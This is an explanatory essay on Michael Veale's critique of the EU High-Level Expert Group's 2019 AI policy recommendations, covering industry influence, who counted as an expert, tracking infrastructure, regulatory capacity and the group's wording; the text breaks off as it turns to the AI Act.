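# Michael Veale's critique of the EU expert group's 2019 recommendations on AI policy

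## What did the expert group recommend, and why did Veale respond?

In June 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group, or AI HLEG) advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, in a document called *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (the Recommendations). Michael Veale, a technology law scholar at University College London, criticised this advice in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in January 2020. His article, *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations of the EU High-Level Expert Group*, found "significant deficits in a range of areas" (Veale, 2020). The Recommendations were not binding, but they mattered because nearly all EU legislation starts as a Commission proposal, and the Commission's next president had promised a law on AI.

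### Why the Commission set up the group

The European Commission put out a call for AI experts on 9 March 2018 and published its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April. The strategy had three pillars: more public and private investment to boost the uptake of AI, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. The call drew nearly 500 applications, and on 14 June the Commission named 52 members of the expert group from universities, business and civil society, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The group first met on 27 June.

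EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the group's formal mission as "to support the implementation of the European initiative on AI". The Commission had therefore chosen its goals, including faster uptake of AI, before the experts first met, and it wanted their help in reaching them. Within that limit the group's remit was wide, covering future policy, ethical and legal issues, and the effects of AI on the economy and society.

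The group had to write two documents for the Commission. The first would propose ethics guidelines on matters such as fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The second would recommend what the EU should do about AI in the medium and long term. The Commission meant to use these recommendations to make new policy, evaluate existing legislation and plan its next digital strategy. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence* reported at the time that the Commission wanted the guidelines by the end of 2018 and the recommendations by mid-2019. The group also steered the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone interested in AI, whose members commented on the drafts.

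### The Ethics Guidelines

The expert group (AI HLEG) published a first draft of its guidelines, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, in December 2018. The group wrote that it did not intend the text as a substitute for policymaking or regulation. It left regulation to its second document, the Recommendations, then due in May 2019.

The final version, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the Ethics Guidelines), came out on 8 April 2019. The group defines "trustworthy AI", its guiding phrase, as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The definition covers the actors and processes around a system as well as the system itself, so sound software used carelessly would not meet it.

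The Ethics Guidelines run from the abstract to the concrete. They start from fundamental rights and ethical principles. From these the group derived seven requirements, which Ní Cheallacháin (2019), in *An EU Approach to AI*, lists. Put plainly, they ask that:

- people keep their agency and can oversee the system
- the system is robust and safe
- its makers and users protect privacy and govern data properly
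- its workings are transparent
- it treats people fairly, without discrimination, and allows for their diversity
- it serves society and the environment
- someone is accountable for it

The last part is a voluntary assessment list of questions under each requirement that developers and deployers can ask about their own systems. The group opened a trial of the list in June 2019, took comments until 1 December and planned a revised version for early 2020. By then the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, himself a member of the group, had already criticized the Ethics Guidelines as ethics washing (using talk of ethics to look responsible and delay binding rules).

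By the spring of 2019, the group had described the kind of AI it wanted for Europe but not the laws, money or institutions that might produce it. It acknowledged this in the summary of its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, which called the Ethics Guidelines an important first step but "not enough" to secure AI's benefits.

### What the Recommendations contain

The group presented the Recommendations on 26 June 2019, at the first assembly of the AI Alliance. The 52-page document contains 33 numbered recommendations addressed to the EU institutions and the member states. Many of these are divided into separate proposals, numbered, for example, 26.4 or 29.2. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose founders worked on the Recommendations, puts the total at over a hundred in its notice *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*.

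The first half of the recommendations covers four areas where the group expected AI to bring benefits: people and society, the private sector, the public sector, and research. The second half covers the means, which the group called enablers: data and infrastructure, skills and education, governance and regulation, and funding and investment.

The proposals on people and society drew most of the press coverage. The best known is a call to ban "AI enabled mass scale scoring of individuals", as ALLAI's list puts it. Engadget's *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems* (2019) linked it to growing anxiety about "social credit" systems, which rate how good a citizen someone is. Ní Cheallacháin thought it could be read as implicit disapproval of the scoring system then on trial in China. The experts also asked governments to avoid disproportionate and mass surveillance.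 VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quoted their warning that, although a state might be tempted to "secure society" by watching everyone, this would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". The experts wanted clear and strict rules for surveillance in the name of national security.

Other proposals in the same chapter are closer to consumer and labour law. An AI system that deals with a person should disclose that it is not human. Suppliers of consumer AI products should have a duty of care to make their services accessible. Workers should have representation and a say when AI enters the workplace, and children should reach adulthood with a "clean data slate".

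The group mostly wanted companies to use more AI, and sooner. It asked governments to earmark money for digitisation, give small and medium-sized firms technical help, and bring companies, researchers and officials together in alliances for each strategic sector. It also proposed that the state act as a platform for AI development. For example, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2019), a public body's contract with a company might oblige the company to hand back data that is of general public interest and not proprietary to it, so that others can reuse it. The group also wanted public bodies to apply the Ethics Guidelines to the AI they deploy. Its advice on research was more conventional, and Science|Business' *Commission-appointed panel publishes recommendations for artificial intelligence research* (2019) summed it up as a roadmap, more funding, more researchers and more capacity.

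In its chapters on means, the group favoured shared European data infrastructures and common standards, and suggested a scheme for individuals to donate data for specific purposes. It proposed a European framework of AI competences, an annual AI Awareness Day, and 720 professorial chairs in the ethics of AI, one for every major European university. The Commission later ignored the plan for chairs, according to a complaint in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The group also asked for a European Transition Fund and for more retraining support from existing EU funds. In December 2018, the Commission and the member states had already set a target of at least €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment.

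One of the eight chapters covers regulation, and it has the most bearing on later law. The group recommended that the EU start by mapping and evaluating every existing law relevant to AI. The experts thought, for example, that data protection rules might be too rigid when researchers want access to public data, and too weak where they leave non-personal data outside the duties of transparency and explanation.

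The group advised "a risk-based approach" to new rules, in which the law sorts uses of AI into classes by how much harm they could do and places more obligations on the riskier classes. For example, a system that helps decide who gets a loan might carry more duties than a music recommender. The group asked for a precautionary approach to the riskiest AI, under which regulators may act before anyone has proved harm. It also wanted policymakers to consider a compulsory assessment of whether systems that could significantly affect people's lives meet the standard of trustworthy AI. This would have made the voluntary exercise of April 2019 a legal duty for some systems.

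In the same chapter, the experts were cautious about law. They preferred regulation by principle and warned that prescriptive rules could stifle innovation. They recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. They advised against giving AI systems or robots legal personality, which would let a machine hold rights and liabilities as a company does. They also recommended that policymakers define red lines in dialogue with stakeholders. Red lines are uses of AI that the law should prohibit whatever safeguards a developer offers.

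The Recommendations contained both an industrial programme and a set of civil liberties demands, and members of the group emphasised different parts. DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a technology trade association whose director-general helped lead the work on the regulation chapter, disagreed with some recommendations but fully supported the overall approach. It singled out the sandboxes, the data sharing and the regulation by principle and risk. *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, by Access Now, a digital rights organisation that also had a member in the group, welcomed the proposed ban on scoring but objected that the overriding aim of the Recommendations was to get as much AI as possible into use as soon as possible. The Recommendations therefore had a critic inside the group on the day they appeared, some months before Veale wrote.

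### Why the advice mattered

The experts finished their work in the sitting Commission's last months. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* previewed the Recommendations under the heading "An agenda for the next Commission", before anyone knew who would lead it. EU leaders nominated Ursula von der Leyen on 2 July 2019. Later that month, in *A Union that Strives for More*, the political guidelines she put to the European Parliament, she promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office.

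The new president's promise of a law on a very short deadline made the three-week-old Recommendations more important, because the Commission already had a long list of proposals from a group it had appointed for the purpose. In his abstract, Veale called the Recommendations "heavily anticipated", particularly because of the new president's ambition to regulate.

After the June assembly, the Commission also extended the group's mandate by a year. The group produced a final assessment list and a paper on how to apply the Recommendations in the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing before it disbanded in July 2020. The Commission has since described the group's work as central to its approach to AI, and has named the February 2020 White Paper on AI among the initiatives for which the recommendations served as a resource. The White Paper led to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed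 in April 2021. In the autumn of 2019, a critic could still reasonably hope to influence the group's remaining work and the policy that followed.

### Veale and his article

Veale had by then spent several years studying the law and practice of the systems the group was writing about. *Publications*, his annotated list of works, gives an idea of the range. In data protection, he and Lilian Edwards argued in 2017 that a "right to an explanation" of automated decisions, which many had hoped to find in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was probably not the remedy they were looking for. It would not help with harms to groups, or in the many cases where software supports a human decision without making it.

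With Max Van Kleek and Reuben Binns, he had also interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning systems in the public sector. They found that these people often faced problems that researchers on algorithmic fairness were not trying to solve. For instance, staff gamed the systems, or the data changed after developers had built a model.

His third subject was adtech, the technology that tracks people online to sell advertising. In a study published the same month as the article on the expert group, he and his co-authors scraped the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK to see how they asked for consent to tracking. Among the sites that used one of the five big suppliers of consent pop-ups, only 11.8% had set them up to meet even the legal minimum. That result gave him some reason to ask whether regulators could enforce the rules Europe already had.

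Veale had already responded to the group's earlier ethics guidance, answering the consultation on it with Seda Gürses, a researcher in privacy engineering. In the article's acknowledgements, he thanked her for thinking through many of the same issues with him. He posted a preprint in October 2019, after von der Leyen's election but before she took office on 1 December. He seems to have still been working on the notes in November, when he last checked most of the web pages he cites. The journal put the article online on 23 January 2020, a little over halfway through von der Leyen's first 100 days as president.

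Veale made four main charges. He objected to how the group framed problems, especially to what he calls technosolutionism, the habit of treating social problems as if technology could fix them. He doubted that the group was representative and questioned whose expertise it had relied on. He faulted the experts for neglecting power and infrastructure, which he sees as the basis of today's information economies and their methods of optimisation. He also noted their reluctance to discuss funding for regulators.

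## Who counted as an expert, and how much did industry shape the advice?

Veale questions both whose interests the group represented and what knowledge the Commission counted as expertise. These are separate complaints, because a group split evenly between companies and campaigners could still consist entirely of lawyers, professors and executives, with nobody whose work had been directed by an AI system or who had lost a benefit because of one.

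### Low-level experts

The Commission called its advisers "high-level" experts. Gürses replied with the phrase "low-level experts", which Veale credits to her in his acknowledgements. The phrase refers to people whose knowledge comes from building these systems, organising around them or living with them. For example, a warehouse worker whose shifts depend on an algorithm may know how it fails before its designers do. Veale objected that the communities AI affects were absent from the group.

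Outsiders had one way to contribute, a six-week consultation on the group's draft Ethics Guidelines that opened on 18 December 2018. Over 500 people and organisations responded, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group's work at the Commission. Veale and Gürses submitted a joint response, but respondents were reacting to a text whose terms others had already chosen.

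Veale saw the group's proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics as an example of the expertise it valued. He objected to creating yet more chairs in applied ethics, and asked where people would learn to organise against harmful business models. His examples of such organising were the Google walkout of November 2018, when thousands of employees left their desks over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and Tech Won't Build It, a campaign by technology workers who refuse to work on systems they think harmful.

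Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, gives this argument some support. He finds that the most notable improvements in how companies use technology and how governments regulate it came from collective action by activists, workers, journalists and scholars. Individual engineers with good intentions rarely change a company's strategy, and executives can replace those who protest. One of his cases also shows the limits of organising. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military contract to analyse drone footage, after employees objected, but a few years later it was aggressively seeking defence contracts again.

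Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher in the group who had criticised its Ethics Guidelines, defended the plan for new chairs in Tagesspiegel Background in 2020, writing with a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. They argued that companies needed credible in-house ethicists trained by someone else, and that political institutions needed a new generation educated in philosophy, ethics and AI together. They added that the new professors could hold public debates and bring universities closer to civil society. Metzinger represented the European University Association in the group, so the universities he spoke for would have received the posts.

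Independent training does not protect ethicists once a company employs them. Green describes how Google fired Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Hundreds of professorships might well have produced better research and teaching, but they would not have given anyone inside a company the power to stop a product, which is closer to what Veale was asking about.

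### When expert reports gain influence

Veale also drew on research into global environmental assessments, the large expert reviews that inform policy on problems such as climate change. His source is *Global Environmental Assessments*, a 2006 collection edited by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell and colleagues, who studied why some assessments change what governments do while others have little effect. They concluded that an assessment gains influence when its intended users find it salient, credible and legitimate. Salient means relevant to decisions those users face, credible means technically sound, and legitimate means that the process was fair and took account of their values and concerns.

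Scientists may find a report credible while people who had no part in it dismiss it as someone else's agenda. Mitchell and colleagues therefore treat an assessment as a social process as much as a publication, and they put a lot of weight on who takes part.

In Veale's notes, this research comes directly before the names of two members' organisations, Access Now and BEUC, the European consumer organisation. He seems to have used it to argue that thin representation of civil society would weaken the advice itself, as well as being unfair to those left out. The comparison is helpful but loose, because environmental assessments often have to persuade many governments, whereas the expert group wrote mainly for the Commission, which had picked the members and set their goals. Its advice could influence the Commission without seeming legitimate to anyone else. Some members were disappointed even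 with that influence. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission wrote its 2020 White Paper without direct input from the group, and called the few ethicists in the group "nothing but a fig leaf".

### Counting the members

Published counts of the group's members differ. One count lists 23 from industry, 19 academics and ten from civil society, which matches the 52 people the Commission named. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) lists 26 from business, 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies, a total of 56.

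In *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with group members, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including lobbying associations. The two counts differ only in whether trade bodies such as DIGITALEUROPE are grouped with the companies they represent. Including them makes business half of a group of 52, or 46% of a group of 56.

The remaining figures fit less well. Since the 23, 19 and ten add up to all 52 seats, the three associations must be counted among the academics or civil society. If they are counted as civil society, seven other members remain in that group, close to EUobserver's six. But Klöver and Fanta describe all ten as organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

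The larger total may include people who joined late or attended in another capacity. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), for instance, joined only when a member union gave up its place. Science|Business reported that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency also had a representative alongside the 52 experts. The Commission's standing ethics advisers sent someone to meetings too.

Thiébault Weber, who represented the ETUC, told EUobserver that the process was not democratic and that members did not even know the selection criteria. But the Commission had published criteria in its call for experts. Smuha writes that it also sought a balance of gender, age and geographic origin, and that the 52 members came from 28 countries and were 44% women, but she counts the group's composition among the challenges of the work. Internal documents obtained by EUobserver show that the Commission had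 at first planned for more experts from civil society and fewer from companies. A spokesperson defended the final group as multidisciplinary and diverse in its views.

Ursula Pachl of BEUC pointed out to Klöver and Fanta that the group had no academic expert on data protection. She thought the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by an employee, by DIGITALEUROPE and by the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

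Members' affiliations are a poor guide to how they behaved in the group. Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, counts as an industry member, yet he worked with Metzinger on a list of uses of AI to rule out. Companies got text removed by threatening to leave, but so did two academics. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi said they would go if a section on the long-term risks of very advanced AI stayed in the Ethics Guidelines, and the group cut it to a hint in a footnote.

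A count by employer also doesn't show who funds members' research. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members came from institutions with funding ties to big technology companies. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford had received money from Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both said the funding had not affected their independence. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has studied the industry's lobbying, thought the effect came earlier, because academics who are critical of these companies are less likely to apply for posts the companies fund. Access Now also took money from technology companies but was among the group's sharpest critics of industry, so funding alone does not predict what a member will argue.

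### How the red lines left the Ethics Guidelines

The best evidence of industry pressure concerns the Ethics Guidelines of April 2019. The group had asked Metzinger and Bergmann to define red lines, and the two held several workshops. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification and AI systems that conceal what they are.

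Industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed. According to EUobserver, Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger recalled an ultimatum from the industry side: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Neither expression appears in the final version. Pachl gave a similar account and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, DIGITALEUROPE's director-general, had made sure "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to Klöver and Fanta, though she later described the group as "very diverse". Both accounts come from people who lost the argument, but they agree with each other and with the published text.

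The last part of the Ethics Guidelines still covers these subjects as "critical concerns", which, according to Smuha's summary, include covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. Readers learned that these uses needed careful thought, but not that anyone in the group had wanted to rule them out.

In extracts from his newspaper article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger said he was not proud of the compromise but still considered it the best text in the world on the subject. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only people can deserve trust, and thought the phrase served to develop markets and decorate an investment strategy. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Olle Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. He had helped Metzinger draft passages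 that did not make it into the final version.

In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), Metzinger made the wider charge that corporations had created an ethics-washing industry, partly by funding academic research. Green uses the term "ethics washing" for a broader pattern and compares the loss of the red lines with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the safety of genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the scientists presented what remained as a technical matter that they could govern themselves.

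Work on ethics delayed work on law inside the expert group. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 because it feared that the Ethics Guidelines would be late, and the discussions were still on hold when the guidelines came out. DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws, benefited from the pause. That doesn't show that DIGITALEUROPE caused it, since a group with two large documents to write in a year could have run out of time anyway.

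Smuha sees the relation between ethics and law differently. In her view, the guidelines were one step towards a fuller system of rules. They told developers what to do on top of their existing legal duties, and the Recommendations would then go "beyond ethical guidance". She also thinks the group needed companies in it, because philosophers alone could not turn a principle such as human autonomy into steps for an engineer. Those steps were meant to stop the guidelines from becoming an empty public relations exercise.

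Her article defends the group, but it came out in 2019, before Veale's, so it is not a reply to him. It convincingly rebuts the charge that ethics was meant to replace law, because the Commission had asked for both documents from the start. It answers Metzinger's complaint about the wording less well, since even a voluntary text can list things that nobody should do.

### Did industry capture the Recommendations?

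In February 2020, MIT Technology Review reported that Veale found the new White Paper disappointing after a similarly lacklustre report from the expert group, "which was considered 'heavily captured by industry.'" The quoted words may be Veale's, since the sentence reports his views, but "was considered" could also mean that he was describing a common opinion. Capture normally means that an interest has gained control of a body meant to serve the public, which is a much stronger claim than "problematic representativeness", the phrase Veale uses in the short summary on his publications page.

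The evidence about industry's influence on the Recommendations is thinner and mixed. Pachl, a consumer advocate, and Bonefeld-Dahl, an industry lobbyist, were jointly responsible for drafting the proposals on regulation. Pachl later told EUobserver that these "ended up being a rather watered-down part of the overall report". Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now's member of the group, wanted clarity on safeguards, red lines and enforcement, not "more AI uptake across all sectors in Europe". Access Now objected to the aim of maximum uptake and called for future work to include underrepresented voices. It had been warmer about the Ethics Guidelines in April, when its *Laying down the law on AI* supported their values and objectives but called them only a first step.

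Industry did not get everything it asked for. When Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's own ethics guidelines into the group's text, other members refused. The subjects on Metzinger and Bergmann's list also returned in the June Recommendations. The founders of ALLAI, including Dignum, were proud of the Recommendations and published a list of the most striking ones, which included the ban on scoring, an end to unjustified biometric tracking and identification, and limits on the development of automated lethal weapons. The proposed duty of disclosure dealt with AI that conceals what it is. Only the scoring proposal was plainly a ban. The term "red lines" also returned, but the group left the decision on where to draw them to later talks with stakeholders, which would give companies another chance to argue their case.

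The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of AI, thought the group had emphasised ethics too much. In its response to the Recommendations, *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, Chivot (2019) welcomed the regulatory sandboxes, the larger data sets and the warning against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation". But she saw little evidence that AI from outside Europe was untrustworthy, or that ethical AI had a significant market. She wanted impact assessments to stay voluntary, and companies that carried them out to have some protection from liability. She also criticised the group for not examining how the GDPR held AI back.

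Her objections are evidence against capture in the strict sense, because a group controlled by industry would be unlikely to have suggested compulsory assessments for private companies. But the proposals she praised include sandboxes and caution about detailed rules, which DIGITALEUROPE had also singled out for praise. Industry had got much of what it wanted on both.

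## What did Veale say the recommendations left out?

Veale also criticised the advice itself, including how it framed the problems that AI was meant to solve.

### When not to use AI

Veale argued that policy should help people see when not to use AI and how to define the problem they want to solve. He compared this to Discworld, Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy series, in which much of a wizard's skill lies in knowing when not to use magic.

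Textbooks on policy give similar advice. Veale cites one by Eugene Bardach, who makes defining the problem the first step and warns analysts not to hide a solution in the definition. For example, a hospital that defines its problem as the lack of an AI system to predict missed appointments rules out other ways to reduce them, such as evening clinics or a better bus service.

Some problems are hard to define because people disagree about both the facts and the values at stake. The political scientist Robert Hoppe, whom Veale also cites, calls these problems unstructured. Crime in a city is an example, because residents may disagree about what causes it and which crimes matter most. A developer who builds a system to predict crime has to choose something to measure, such as arrests. That choice decides part of the residents' disagreement without their input, and making the system more accurate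 doesn't change that.

Much in the Recommendations supports this criticism. According to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), the group wanted to boost the uptake of AI "across sectors" and to encourage tools that protect vulnerable people. In *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the British trade association techUK welcomed the idea of using public procurement to increase the adoption of AI. A government that buys AI for this reason has decided to use it before examining the problem it is meant to solve.

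The group did name some uses of AI that it wanted governments to forbid or avoid, such as mass scoring and mass surveillance, but these are uses that would do serious harm. Veale's point also covers the much more common case where AI is harmless but useless, or where it takes money away from something that would work better. Testing whether a system is lawful, ethical and robust might not reveal this, since a system can meet all three criteria and still address the wrong problem.

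The Commission's strategy already aimed for faster uptake of AI, so experts appointed to support it were likely to write about where to use it. They could still have advised public bodies to compare AI with the alternatives before buying it. That would also have served the strategy, because failed projects do little to increase uptake.

### Tracking and experiments

Veale used "infrastructure" to mean computing power and the systems companies use to collect data, track people and run experiments on them. He thought the group had paid attention to models and computing power but not to these systems.

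The group did worry about "the lack of well performing cloud infrastructure respecting European norms and values", which it thought could put data at risk and stifle innovation. techUK, which quotes this passage, found it too negative about cloud computing. The group also wanted security infrastructure for AI and better ways for organisations to share data.

Online advertising shows why Veale thinks this is too narrow. Veale cites studies of tracking on websites and in mobile apps, where the basic process is as follows:

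1. A news site includes code from an advertising company, so a reader's browser contacts that company whenever it loads a page.
2. The company recognises the browser from other sites that carry its code, and builds up a record of what the reader looks at.
3. When there is space for an advertisement, an automated auction called real-time bidding offers it to many potential buyers, along with information about the page and the reader.
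4. Each buyer's model estimates how likely the reader is to click, and the buyer bids accordingly.
5. The winner shows its advertisement and records what the reader does, which gives its model another example to learn from.

Companies can also show different versions of an advertisement to different people and keep whichever earns more. The model depends on data from the tracking, its predictions make the tracking profitable, and the experiments improve both. An auditor could check the model for bias and accuracy and find nothing wrong, and the tracking would continue unchanged. Veale therefore argues that policymakers cannot treat AI models separately from business models.

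The group did not ignore tracking, so his criticism needs some qualification. The AI HLEG proposals that ALLAI picked out include one to "counter commercial surveillance of individuals and society" and another against unjustified tracking through biometric recognition. But the group treated surveillance mainly as a danger to people, in the first half of the document, and data mainly as a resource for AI, in the second. A reader of only the second half could easily miss that surveillance is one way companies get the data.

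The distinction matters for the group's proposals on data sharing. TechHQ's *EU could make AI knowledge transfer obligatory* quotes the group as suggesting a "data access regime" on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A company with valuable data would have to let others use it on those terms, which could help a small company that has a good idea but no data.

In a later chapter on data and power, first posted in 2023, Veale argues that data can matter less than the capacity for "experimentation and intervention", which is hard to open up to others. For example, a rival with a copy of a search engine's records could learn what people clicked on last year, but still couldn't change the results page for a million people tomorrow and watch what they do. The chapter develops the argument much further than the 2020 abstract, but it helps explain why Veale thought attention to data and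 computing was not enough.

Encryption does not solve this problem either. The group supported research on encryption and other secure ways to share data, which can protect people from leaks and snooping. However, Veale points out in the same chapter that companies can now analyse data, train models and even target individuals without gathering everyone's data in one place. People's phones do the calculations together, but the company that designed the system decides what they calculate, so it keeps much of its power even though the data stays confidential.

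Interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, might go further, depending on what it covers. Inside Privacy describes common standards for datasets, which would, for instance, let a researcher combine records from two hospitals. TechHQ quotes a stronger proposal that interoperability of data between companies "should be incentivized and required, where appropriate".

Neither is quite the same as making the services interoperable. Veale cites work by Ian Brown and Christopher Marsden on regulating an interoperable internet, and the Data Transfer Project, an effort by Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Twitter. Transferring data lets someone leave a social network with a copy of their photos. If the services were interoperable, that person could still talk to friends who stayed, which would make leaving much easier.

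Veale's abstract also mentions "practices of optimisation", meaning the continual adjustment of a system to improve a chosen measure. These practices can harm people who never use the system. For example, a navigation app might save drivers time by sending them down a quiet street, and make life worse for the people who live there. This can happen even if the app's predictions are accurate, and the residents have no account to close or settings to change. Veale cites work by Gürses and colleagues on "protective optimization technologies", tools that people outside a system can use to resist its effects. The group's requirement that AI should serve society could in principle cover the residents, but it would not give them a way to respond themselves.

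### Who would enforce the rules?

Veale said that existing law was going unenforced and that the expert group had not asked for more regulatory capacity. Regulators need money, staff, technical skills and legal powers to apply the law. A new rule adds to their work and may change little if they cannot keep up with the rules they already have.

Veale supports this part of the article with the 2018–2019 annual reports of two UK regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) and Ofcom (communications). He also cites the European Data Protection Board's February 2019 overview of national authorities' roles and means under the GDPR, and the Information Commissioner's report on adtech and real-time bidding. The adtech report came out on 20 June 2019, six days before the Recommendations, so at least one regulator was already looking closely at the industry.

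Veale's own research on consent pop-ups suggests that the gap between law and practice could be wide. In a later article, he and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that real-time bidding, a practice around which a large industry had grown, was "structurally difficult to reconcile" with European data protection law.

techUK used existing law to make the opposite case. It objected to the group's idea of a compulsory assessment because companies already could not legally deploy AI that harmed a person's human rights. It also thought the proposal to give children a clean data slate overlooked the data protection they already had. There is some force in this, since duplicate rules cost small companies time and may protect nobody. But the argument only works if companies follow the existing rules, and the study of consent pop-ups is evidence that many did not.

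The chapter on regulation only partly supports Veale's criticism, since the group did address oversight. Besides the review of existing laws, Inside Privacy reports that the group wanted governments to harmonise regulation and set up a comprehensive strategy for cooperation between member states. According to techUK, the group also called for "meaningful oversight mechanisms" and for new regulation on the critical concerns in the Ethics Guidelines.

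Veale's own summary of the article is more careful, referring to the group's "reluctance to talk about funding of regulators". Inside Privacy mentions a call for significant new investment and resources to transform the "regulatory and investment environment", and some of that could in theory go to regulators. But the phrase is broad and combines oversight with the promotion of investment. The group was much more exact in its request for 720 university chairs.

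On the day of publication, Access Now similarly found that the Recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights standards.

More money would not have solved everything, because a regulator with enough staff to win a case can still face an infrastructure that is very hard to bring within the law. In 2022, Veale, Midas Nouwens and Cristiana Santos analysed a Belgian decision against IAB Europe, the advertising trade body behind a widely used consent framework. They thought the decision gave regulators a blueprint for a very difficult case, because it made the trade body jointly responsible with the companies in real-time bidding auctions. But they concluded that IAB Europe could not comply with the regulator's orders unless real-time bidding changed fundamentally.

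### Did the wording weaken near power?

Veale said the group tended to write "consider" instead of "develop" or "adopt" when a proposal concerned power. The difference matters because a government can consider a proposal, reject it and still truthfully report that it followed the recommendation.

The wording reported at the time allows a partial test:

| Subject of the proposal | Wording | Reported by |
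|---|---|---|
| Uptake of AI by companies | Boost | Inside Privacy |
| Risk-based approach to new rules | Adopt | AI HLEG, in ALLAI's list |
| Mass scoring of individuals | Ban | AI HLEG, in ALLAI's list |
| Commercial surveillance | Counter | AI HLEG, in ALLAI's list |
| Access to data on fair terms | Consider | TechHQ |
| Interoperability of data between companies | Incentivise, and require "where appropriate" | TechHQ |
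| Return of data by public contractors | Consider | Inside Privacy |
| Compulsory assessment of high-impact AI | Consider | Inside Privacy |
| Data advantages and market power | Consider | AI HLEG, in ALLAI's list |
| Donation of data by individuals | Consider | Inside Privacy |

The pattern is fairly clear where companies might have to hand over data or accept a new duty. An EU directive adopted on 20 June 2019, which Veale cites, already encouraged public bodies to make their information open by default. But the group only wanted governments to consider requiring public contractors to return the data they held.

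This pattern does not hold elsewhere. The group used the strong words "ban" and "counter" for scoring and surveillance, which are certainly matters of power, and it used "consider" for data donation, which threatens no company. The proposal on market power may also be firmer than it looks, because telling competition authorities to consider data advantages when they assess a company's market power instructs them to take those advantages into account.

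This sample probably makes the group look bolder than it was. ALLAI listed only proposals it considered among the "most eye-catching", and proposed bans are more likely to stand out. Some of the caution may also have an innocent explanation, since a new legal duty needs more study than a training course, and experts who are unsure of its effects are right to say so.

A proposal's verbs are also an imperfect measure of how much it would change. "Counter commercial surveillance" is forceful, but a government would still have to work out how to do it. Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts* quotes the group as opposing "unjustified" tracking or identification, which leaves open who decides what is justified. According to the same article, private companies in the West run similar scoring systems, and it was unclear whether a ban would cover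 insurers, creditors or social media platforms.

Others found the text vague for different reasons. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) complained that much of it only recommended "further study" and called the limits on emotional tracking "maddeningly vague". techUK, which wanted fewer new rules, thought many of the proposals were sensible but so broad that people could interpret them in several ways. A company and a campaigner could both support such a proposal while expecting quite different laws.

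Veale contrasted the expert group with the German Data Ethics Commission, which the federal government appointed in 2018 and which published its report in October 2019. The commission sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by how much harm they could do, and recommended a complete or partial ban at the highest level. The expert group had also wanted rules based on risk, but left most of its red lines for later discussion. The commission also said that supervisory authorities needed adequate money, staff and technical resources, a subject on which Veale found the expert group reluctant. The commission's task was easier in one respect, because it was not also writing an investment plan for AI.

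## How far did the AI Act bear the critique out?

Veale's article criticised policy advice, and none of the four charges in its abstract is a prediction about legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act fifteen months after the article came out, and the European Parliament and the member states then rewrote parts of the proposal. If a fault he found in the Recommendations also appears in the Act, that doesn't show that the expert group caused it or that he predicted it. His detailed objections to the Act come from *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a later analysis of the proposal that he wrote with Zuiderveen Borgesius.

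### From the White Paper to the omnibus

The White Paper of February 2020 proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI and left other uses mostly to existing law and voluntary labels. A leaked draft included a moratorium on facial recognition, which the Commission removed before publication.

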